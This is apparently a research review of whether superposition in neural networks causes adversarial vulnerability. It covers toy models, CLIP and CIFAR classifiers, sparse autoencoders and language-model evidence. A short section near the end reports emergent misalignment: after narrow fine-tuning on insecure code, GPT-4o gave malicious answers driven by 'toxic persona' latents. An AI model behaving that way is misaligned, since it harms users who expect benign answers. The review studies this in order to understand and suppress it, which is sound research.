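Elhage and colleagues tested this idea on their toy autoencoders, whose inputs are lists of feature strengths. They allowed changes of up to 10% of the average length of the input vectors. They calculated the most harmful changes directly because a gradient search had trouble: when features are very sparse, most of the ReLUs output zero, which leaves no gradient to follow. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how far this explains adversarial images in practice, since they found some theories that don't involve superposition compelling.

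Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a gradient search with added noise to avoid the ReLU problem. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features settled into opposite pairs. Both experiments controlled superposition by making the features sparser, which also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should work against the trend, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open for an attack to pass through.

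They also ran the experiment in the other direction with adversarial training, which adds perturbed inputs to the training data. Adversarially trained networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined in detail, the average interference between features was about twice as large without adversarial training. This comparison is better evidence of a link because it keeps the sparsity of the original data fixed. But it shows that training for robustness reduces superposition, which doesn't quite show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

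Many of the adversarially trained networks were more robust than we would expect from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others. The dip in vulnerability at opposite pairs fits this, since each feature then overlaps with only one other. Elhage and colleagues also briefly tried adversarial training and needed perturbations as large as 80% of the input length to remove superposition completely.

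### A task with a known right answer

There is no known formula for the right label of a perturbed photograph, so Stevinson and colleagues built an artificial task that has one. The input is several groups of numbers, one per class, and the right answer is the class whose group has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input into a narrow layer, where each class has a direction, and scores each class by the inner product of the compressed input with that direction. If there are more classes than dimensions in this layer, some of the directions must overlap. The networks were right more than 95% of the time. A perturbation counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the right answer.

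To raise the score of class B relative to class A as much as possible, a perturbation of fixed length should change each input number i in proportion to

vᵢ·(w_B − w_A)

where vᵢ is the direction along which the layer stores that number, and w_A and w_B are the directions of the two classes. If the direction of a third class, C, overlaps with this difference, the best perturbation also changes the inputs for C, although C has nothing to do with either class. This could explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise to people.

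Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the perturbations that a gradient search found. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. For random directions it was 0.

This agreement is weaker evidence for interference than it appears, because the predicted perturbation in a linear network is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. A gradient search should therefore find something close to it whether or not the class directions overlap. Two search methods without access to the gradient found perturbations that matched the prediction less closely, with similarities of 0.79 and 0.55 for 90 classes.

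Removing the overlap is a better test. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size tested. With perpendicular directions, each class's score depends only on its own group of numbers, so a perturbation that changes the network's answer also changes the right answer.

Adding overlap, by increasing the number of classes without adding dimensions, lowered accuracy under attack. With two dimensions, accuracy fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% with five classes to 33.5% with twenty. Some of this fall may come from the task itself, since the largest sums tend to be closer together when there are more classes.

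In this task, then, overlap between class directions is enough to make a network vulnerable, and removing the overlap makes it safe. Removing it works here because the task is so simple that a network with perpendicular class directions solves it almost perfectly, leaving an attacker no mistakes to exploit. A photograph classifier can make mistakes for many other reasons, even if its class directions are perpendicular.

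### Attacks that work on more than one network

An adversarial image made for one network often fools another, even one trained from different random weights. Stevinson and colleagues used their artificial task to test whether a shared arrangement of features could explain this. They changed which groups of inputs tended to be active together and compared networks trained from different seeds.

When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of successful attacks also worked on another network. When the classes came in pairs that were active together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours tended to be active together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

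Stevinson and colleagues also proved that two networks have the same best perturbations if their directions differ only by a rotation. But two linear networks related in this way give identical scores on every input, so they share every mistake, whatever its cause. The experiment shows how patterns in the data can lead separately trained networks to share a weakness, but not that the weakness has to come from overlap.

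### An image classifier with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They inserted a linear layer with 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions between the main network and the class scores. With fewer dimensions, the ten class directions had to overlap more.

In one of their examples, a perturbation that makes the network classify a truck as a car also lowers the score for "horse" and raises the score for "ship". To test whether overlap predicts such side effects, they made two lists for every successful attack, leaving out the original class and the one the network wrongly chose. The first list gave the overlap between each remaining class's direction and the difference between the directions of the two excluded classes. The second gave how much the perturbation changed each remaining class's score. The table shows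 the correlation between the two lists, together with the network's accuracy.

| Dimensions in the added layer | Average overlap between class directions | Correlation between the lists | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

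The overlap predicted the side effects well when the layer was narrow. The same trend appeared on three other sets of photographs and in two other types of network. Part of this trend is unavoidable. In a two-dimensional layer, moving an image from "truck" towards "car" uses one dimension, so the perturbation can vary in only one other. In a ten-dimensional layer, it can vary in nine others, so the side effects can differ much more from the prediction.

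The last column is a bigger problem for the superposition explanation. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions removed four fifths of the overlap, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. If every image classified correctly under attack was also classified correctly before it, the attack succeeded on 80% of the correctly classified images with the narrowest layer and 85% with the widest. The remaining overlap of 0.12 is close to 0.11, the overlap between ten directions that are as far apart as possible. In the artificial task, attacks stopped working when there were as many dimensions as classes, but here they worked about as well as with 2 dimensions.

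Stevinson and colleagues use these numbers to reject the alternative explanation that networks with a narrow layer are simply worse at everything. As the layer widened, accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images rose from 50% to 77%, while accuracy under attack barely changed. Their argument is reasonable, but it also follows from the numbers that overlap between the class directions isn't the main cause of the vulnerability. Superposition in the transformer's twelve earlier layers could still be responsible, since the experiment did nothing to reduce it.

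In another experiment, they left out the narrow layer and increased weight decay instead. The number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that ordinary regularisation may create this kind of vulnerability. But the correlation describes the pattern of the attacks, not whether more of them succeeded.

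Confusion between classes could also cause the overlap. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 learned similar arrangements from different seeds, with "cat" close to "dog". When Stevinson and colleagues started from a network trained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100% and the shared arrangement disappeared. They suggest that the arrangement reflects which classes are hard for a network to distinguish. If so, visual similarity could produce both the confusion and the overlap.

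### What adversarial training does to sparse autoencoders

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial images, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Two groups have used SAEs to check this in hidden layers, where the features are unknown.

Gorton and Lewis trained top-k SAEs with 8, 16 or 32 active latents on several versions of ResNet18, a convolutional classifier, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. One version was trained normally, and the others were trained adversarially with perturbations of increasing size. For the same number of active latents, the reconstruction error was lower in the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks have less superposition, because reconstruction is easier when there are fewer features in total, fewer active on each image and less overlap between them. They could think of no other change that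 would lower the error.

But the SAE's reconstruction error can fall without any change in the overlap between features. Suppose an image activates 20 perpendicular features in one layer and 60 in another. An SAE with 32 active latents can reconstruct the first layer exactly but not the second, although the features don't overlap in either layer. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small patterns in the image, so it could lower the SAE's error by leaving fewer features active.

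Gorton and Lewis also counted active latents on ordinary and attacked images. A strong attack raised the average from 126 to 351 in the last stage of the network, and by between 12% and 39% in earlier layers. One would expect this increase if attacks work by activating many features at once, but also if an SAE uses more latents to describe activation vectors unlike those it was trained on. Activation vectors that are equally unusual but don't fool the network would be a useful control.

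Stevinson and colleagues ran a preliminary test on a version of CLIP, using SAEs from *Prisma*. They took images that CLIP misclassified after an attack and replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. Doing this in any of three early and middle layers restored the right label for only 1% or 2% of the images. Doing it in the last layer restored the label for 11%, but also made CLIP misclassify 14% of the unaltered images. The SAEs therefore preserve most of what makes the attacks work, so they can be used to study attacks on CLIP, but the test doesn't show whether overlap is involved.

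### Counting features by entropy

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) measure superposition by how evenly a network uses the latents of an SAE. They add up each latent's activity over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives its share pᵢ. The effective number of features is then

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four latents with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one latent has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, and a result above 1 is supposed to mean that features have to share dimensions. In a test on 100 toy networks with known features, the measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights.

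Adversarial training could raise or lower the number of features. In small networks that classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, the number as much as doubled with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. The effect also depended on the network's width. Single-layer networks with 8 units lost features on every version of the digit task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. The rise disappeared when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width.

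Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one without it has to drop some. This contradicts the simple prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They admit they can't explain all their results, such as those from some networks where moderate adversarial training raised the feature count but stronger training pushed it below its starting level.

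### Why the two measures can disagree

The SAE error depends heavily on how many features are active on a single image, while the entropy-based count depends on how many features the network uses across the whole dataset and does not take the reconstruction error into account. Suppose adversarial training changed a layer from 100 features, with 40 active on each image, to 400 features, with 10 active on each image. An SAE with 32 active latents would then have a lower error, which Gorton and Lewis would read as less superposition. If the network used its features evenly, the entropy-based count would rise from 100 to 400, which Bereska and colleagues would read as more superposition.

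Neither measure uses the angles between feature directions. If an SAE learned the sixteen combinations of the eight perpendicular features in the layer described earlier, and all the latents were used equally, F would be 16 and the ratio 2. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE can split one feature into several latents, and recommend using the count only to compare networks analysed in the same way. Even that comparison could mislead if adversarial training changes how the SAE divides the features.

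The two sets of results may not conflict. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so a ResNet-18 probably has much less capacity to spare on ImageNet. Bereska and colleagues would expect the count to fall in that case. Calculating both measures for the same networks would show whether the task or the measure explains the difference. But it wouldn't show that superposition causes vulnerability, because adversarial training changes many other things about a network. Gorton and Lewis say they had no way to control superposition directly in a real model.

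### Vulnerability without overlap

Superposition isn't necessary for adversarial vulnerability, because a detector for a single feature can be vulnerable even if there are no other features to interfere with it. Suppose a linear detector reads the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of equal size that form a vector of length 1. Changing every value by 2/255 in whichever direction raises the output would raise it by 0.43. Changing every value by the same amount in random directions would typically move the output by only 0.008. Goodfellow and co-workers proposed in 2015 that adversarial images work in this way, with many small changes adding up in a nearly linear network.

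Other accounts start from the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where a classifier switches from one label to another. Near an ordinary image, this surface is nearly flat, so the smallest change that crosses it runs almost perpendicular to it. Stevinson and colleagues see superposition as complementing these accounts, because the overlap between features helps determine which way the boundary faces.

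They make a similar argument about work that blames vulnerability on compression into few dimensions. Suppose classes A and B have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and class C lies midway between them at (0.71, 0.71). The best perturbation from A to B does not change the inputs for C. If C is at (0.71, −0.71) instead, the best perturbation lowers its inputs strongly. Both layers have two dimensions and three classes, so only the arrangement of the directions can explain the difference. This is good reason to think that overlap shapes attacks, though the attacks would exist in either case.

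### Fragile patterns in the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known rival explanation. It argues that images contain patterns that predict the label well but can be added or removed by a small change. People don't notice these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy rewards it for using them. The paper calls them non-robust features, where a "feature" is a pattern that predicts the label and need not correspond to a direction inside a network.

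Ilyas and colleagues supported this with an experiment. They perturbed training images so that a network assigned each one to a wrong class, then labelled each image with that wrong class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout, but a new network trained on it classified ordinary test images much better than chance. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got the same result. The perturbations must therefore contain information about the classes that is useful to other networks.

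Gorton and Lewis reply that superposition can explain this too, because a perturbation works by activating combinations of features that are useful in themselves. That is possible, but the new network learns from the pixels, so the perturbation must add patterns to the image that also occur in real members of the class. Their reply therefore includes much of the rival explanation. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that some of these fragile patterns are entangled with patterns that people recognise, while others are artefacts of the dataset.

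Crawford and colleagues argue that fragile patterns explain only some adversarial images. They attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10 and checked whether each perturbation also changed the outputs of four copies trained from different random seeds. They took perturbations that did so to be using a pattern in the data, and called those that affected only the attacked network adversarial bugs. Many of the smallest successful perturbations were bugs, while most of the larger ones used patterns in the data.

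Perturbations designed not to transfer were also easier to undo. When Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes to images with these perturbations, the network returned to the original label 86% of the time, compared with less than 5% for ordinary perturbations.

Superposition could produce both adversarial images that transfer between networks and ones that don't. The resulting weakness should be specific to one network if which features overlap is a matter of chance, but shared by other networks if it depends on the training data. Whether an attack transfers therefore can't show which explanation is right. A better test would be to attack equally wide and accurate networks that differ mainly in how much their features overlap, like the pair proposed earlier for unseen combinations.

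Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability. An attack uses whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, so they expect superposition to matter most in networks that are short of capacity and perhaps much less in others. None of these experiments changed the overlap inside CLIP, so it is unclear which kind CLIP is.

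## How the evidence from language models compares

Language models provide the best evidence that trained networks store features along overlapping directions. The evidence that this overlap causes errors is less direct. In the clearest case of researchers fixing an error by switching off latents, the error came from a feature, but not necessarily from its overlap with other features.

### Neurons that share compound words

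A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Social security" is two tokens, and the pair means something that neither word does alone, so an early layer has to detect the combination. A language has far more common word pairs than a layer has neurons, so Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues expected to find superposition there (*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, 2023). They studied Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and looked for neurons that respond to one of 21 compound words but not when either of its words appears in a different pair.

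They found many neurons that did this almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", but 16 of its 20 strongest responses in 10 billion tokens were to a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

Several such neurons together can identify a phrase that none of them identifies alone. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that each responded to "social security" and to other phrases. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

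A simplified layer shows how many phrases this method could cover. Suppose the layer has 2,000 neurons, about as many as a layer of the smallest Pythia model, and each phrase activates its own set of three neurons at strength 1. There are more than a billion such sets. The activations of the three neurons for "social security" add up to 3 when that phrase is present and to at most 2 when any other single phrase is, so a threshold of 2.5 separates the two cases. But if two other phrases were present at once, one could activate two of the three neurons and the other could activate the third, which would falsely indicate "social security".

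Gurnee and colleagues point out that word pairs avoid this problem, because only one pair can end at any given token. Compound words are therefore an unusually easy case for superposition, because there are a huge number of possible features but only one is active at a time. CLIP's confusions arise in the opposite case, when one vector has to represent several objects.

Rotating perpendicular directions can produce polysemantic neurons, so such neurons do not prove that features overlap. This objection is weaker here because Gurnee and colleagues measured the neurons after GELU, a nonlinear function whose output never falls below about −0.17, so a feature that can be active alone cannot have a direction with large negative entries. Two directions without negative entries are perpendicular only if they share no neurons. The rotated "red" and "square" directions in the earlier example needed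 a negative entry to share neurons and stay perpendicular. Shared neurons are therefore better evidence of overlap in this study than in the study of CLIP's neurons, which used the outputs of the MLP layers.

The study does not show that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, and Shi and colleagues note that this was not its aim. A group of neurons can also identify something without superposition. For example, a layer could detect living female footballers with one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "plays football". Gurnee and colleagues say that checking which neurons are active together can't always distinguish this case from superposition.

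Gurnee and colleagues also found features that each seemed to have a dedicated neuron, mostly in the middle layers. One neuron in the smallest model responded to French text, and switching it off raised the loss on French by 8%. In the largest model, switching off a single French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. They suggest that the model represents such features with less interference because they are important. If the same is true of vision encoders, common properties such as colours may be subject to less interference than rare ones, which would make interference a less likely cause of swapped colours.

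### Dictionaries with millions of latents

Later studies of language models trained very wide SAEs instead of searching for individual neurons. Shi and colleagues list a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 and one of 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet. Both are hundreds of times as wide as the CLIP dictionaries in *Prisma*.

The researchers chose these widths before training, so they are not counts of features. Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet ever became active. Even the number of active latents depends on the training method. Without special measures, up to 90% of latents in very wide dictionaries can stay inactive, but an improved method reduced this to 7% in the GPT-4 dictionary. The Gemma Scope paper warns that many of its latents probably overlap, and that finding 30 million latents would not show that there are 30 million features.

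If a model's predictions improve as a wider dictionary is used to reconstruct its activations, that would be one sign that the wider dictionary has found more of the model's features. Yıldırım (2026, *Superposition Is Not Necessary*) enlarged the dictionary from half to four times the layer's width in a small transformer that forecasts time series, and the forecasting error changed by only 0.214% on average.

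The output layer of a language model gives a more reliable count of directions, because it has a separate one for every token the model can produce. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) notes that a model may have more than 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions, so these directions have to overlap. Researchers can read them from the weights without an SAE. The argument resembles the one about CLIP's 1,000 ImageNet classes, but the language model has far more directions per dimension.

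### How loss depends on width

The loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow. Liu and colleagues propose that much of this improvement comes from reduced interference. They began with a version of the toy autoencoder in which some features are more common than others, and used weight decay to control superposition without changing the data. Strong weight decay shortened the directions of rare features until the network dropped them, leaving about as many features as dimensions. A reversed form of weight decay pushed every direction towards length 1, so the network kept nearly all the features, with overlapping directions.

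With little superposition, the loss came mainly from the dropped features, so its fall with width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, it came mainly from interference, which depends on the squared overlaps between directions. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

which is close to 1/m when there are many more features than dimensions. Doubling the width therefore halves this minimum. In the toy networks with strong superposition, the loss also fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, unless a few features were much more common than the rest.

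At the same width, the networks with more superposition had a lower loss. Representing a feature with some interference was better than not representing it at all. This complicates the prediction that reducing overlap at a fixed width should reduce errors on combinations. A network that reduces overlap by dropping features may make fewer errors from interference but more errors overall. A fair experiment would have to check that both networks represent the same features.

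Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured the overlaps between token directions in the output layer. The average squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/m. They also fitted the loss with the formula

L = C/m^α + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of the text. The fitted value of α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's prediction of 1. At this value, doubling the width would remove about 47% of the first term.

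The measured overlaps only weakly support this explanation, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. An untrained output layer with random weights would therefore show the same pattern. The fit to the loss is more informative, but wider models also tend to have more layers and more parameters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth also affects the loss and argue that its contribution should be similar in size to that of width, but their data cannot separate the two effects. A stronger test would change the overlap in language models of the same width and depth, as Liu and colleagues did in the toy networks.

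The measurements also leave out the layers in which a model combines concepts. Shi and colleagues point out that the study measured only the output layer and assumed that tokens are the model's features. An average loss does not show which predictions interference affected. Tokens with similar output directions often have similar meanings, so a model might confuse them even without interference.

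Toy models give different results for how much interference increases the loss when several features are active. Liu and colleagues found that the loss rose roughly in proportion to the number of active features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports a linear rise only in networks too narrow to represent every feature. Above a critical width, the loss grew roughly with the square of the number of active features and fell in inverse proportion to the width. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the loss under the linear rule and quadruples it under the quadratic rule. The quadratic rule would fit the idea that combinations of features are especially vulnerable to interference, although neither result identifies particular combinations that fail.

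### Removing a gender cue

A classifier can fail on a new combination of features because it learned to rely on the wrong one. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) deliberately created this problem by training a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Its accuracy was only 24.4% on the group where it did worst.

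To find the cause, they estimated how much each SAE latent affected the classifier's output, which left 67 latents to inspect. They read text that activated each one and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including latents for female names and pronouns. Setting these 55 to zero raised the worst group's accuracy to 76.0%. They chose the latents without using any biographies of female professors or male nurses.

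The table compares this with other changes to the classifier. The "gender" column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so a classifier that ignored gender would score about 50%.

| Change to the classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
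| 55 neurons neutralised | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on all four groups instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Marks and colleagues chose the neurons using labelled examples from all four groups, which gave the neuron method an advantage. Removing those neurons still helped much less than removing the features, which suggests that information about gender is spread over neurons that also do other things, whether or not the features overlap.

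The experiment shows that gender features caused many of the classifier's errors, but not that overlap between features did, because the same errors would occur if the features were perpendicular. Suppose gender has strength +2 for men and −2 for women, and profession has strength +1 for professors and −1 for nurses, along perpendicular directions. The training set then contains only male professors, at (2, 1), and female nurses, at (−2, −1). The largest-margin classifier adds twice the first number to the second and predicts "professor" if the result is positive.

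A female professor has the vector (−2, 1), which gives −3, so the classifier labels her a nurse. A male nurse has (2, −1), which gives 3, so the classifier labels him a professor. Setting the gender feature to zero changes these results to 1 and −1, which makes both labels correct. The classifier fails because its training set contains only two of the four combinations of gender and profession, so it cannot learn which property matters. For this reason, the theory of unseen combinations assumes at least three of the four.

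Other researchers have questioned how much the repair depends on features inside the model. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, found that much of the improvement came from latents in the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector before the model processes any context. Switching off only the other latents gave a worst-group accuracy of 58.5%. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the text and training a new classifier on an earlier layer gave 89.2%.

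However, latents in a later layer can also be enough. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reports that accuracy on profession rose from 59% to 86% with embedding latents alone, and to 90% with a single top-k SAE on a later layer of Pythia-70M. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) extends the gender test to the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

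In a similar experiment on CLIP, researchers could switch off a "green square" latent when the picture contains a red square and a green circle. If CLIP then gave the swapped caption, "a green square and a red circle", a lower score, that latent would have contributed to the error. Researchers would still have to show that the latent was active because of overlap between feature directions.

### Unwanted behaviour after narrow fine-tuning

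A language model can also change in ways that its new training data do not directly teach. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after further training on deliberately insecure code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The study compared the model's SAE latents before and after such training and found several for "misaligned personas". One for a toxic persona controlled the behaviour most strongly.

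OpenAI's later post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* explains that the search began with the latents whose activations rose most after training on bad advice. Several of these represented misaligned personas, and interventions showed that they helped cause the misaligned behaviour. As with the profession classifier, this identifies features that contribute to a failure but doesn't test whether their directions overlap with those of other features.

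Overlap could produce the same result. Suppose the directions for "insecure code" and "toxic persona" have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and further training raises the strength of "insecure code" by 2. The reading for "toxic persona" would then rise by 0.6 even if the training data contained nothing toxic. Alternatively, training might strengthen the toxic persona itself, because a malicious character would probably write insecure code. Suppressing the toxic persona could reduce the bad behaviour in either case, so its success would not show which explanation is right.

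A better test would compare training sets that are equally harmful in content but activate features that overlap to different degrees with "toxic persona". Removing the examples whose activations lie closest to that direction would not isolate the effect of overlap, because those examples may also be the most harmful. Researchers would also need to find the same overlap with more than one SAE.

### What images and text allow researchers to test

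Vision and language SAEs differ less than the density of the CLIP dictionaries might suggest. Marks and colleagues' SAEs for Pythia-70M had 54 to 108 active latents on the vectors passed from layer to layer, but 127 to 215 on the outputs of attention layers. The number of active latents therefore depends heavily on which part of a model researchers analyze, as well as on whether the model processes images or text.

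| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of input | A square patch, with an extra token that summarises the whole image | A word or a piece of a word |
| Active latents per token | Averages from 10 to about 2,000 in CLIP, depending on the layer, token and SAE | 12 to 74 in good SAEs for GPT-2 Small, and 3 to 215 in SAEs for Pythia-70M |
| Are the true features known? | No, but researchers know every property they put into a rendered scene | No, but the output layer has a known list of tokens |
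| Failures studied | Swapped colours and shapes, unseen combinations, adversarial images | Reliance on gender, unwanted behaviour after fine-tuning, errors on artificial commands |
| Interventions | Replacing activations with reconstructions, steering image generators, changing the width of an added layer | Switching latents off, steering the model's answers |

Researchers can control which features are active together more easily in images than in text. They can render every combination of colour, shape and position equally often, or swap the colours of two objects and keep everything else fixed. Colours and angles can change gradually, so researchers can vary the strength of a feature as well as its presence.

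Changing one property at a time is harder in text than in images. Replacing "red" with "green" may also change how common the phrase is, and some combinations of words make little sense. Word order also often gives the model an explicit cue to which properties belong together, as in "a red square and a green circle". Researchers can still make useful controlled pairs. To study grammar, Marks and colleagues compared sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, such as "the teacher" and "the teachers".

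Researchers can control what appears in rendered scenes, but these scenes may look unlike the photographs used to train a vision encoder. An encoder could fail on them because of their unfamiliar style, even if it handles the same combinations well in photographs. A good test would therefore repeat the comparison on edited photographs, where researchers can change one property and leave the rest of the picture intact.

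Researchers studying language models have more shared tools. Gemma Scope provides more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer of two models and some layers of a third, whereas *Prisma* has just over 80 for vision encoders. With shared dictionaries and benchmarks, several groups can test the same latents and compare different SAEs. For example, shared tools let other researchers repeat the profession classifier test with different latents and layers, and they discovered how much of the original improvement came from recognising individual words.
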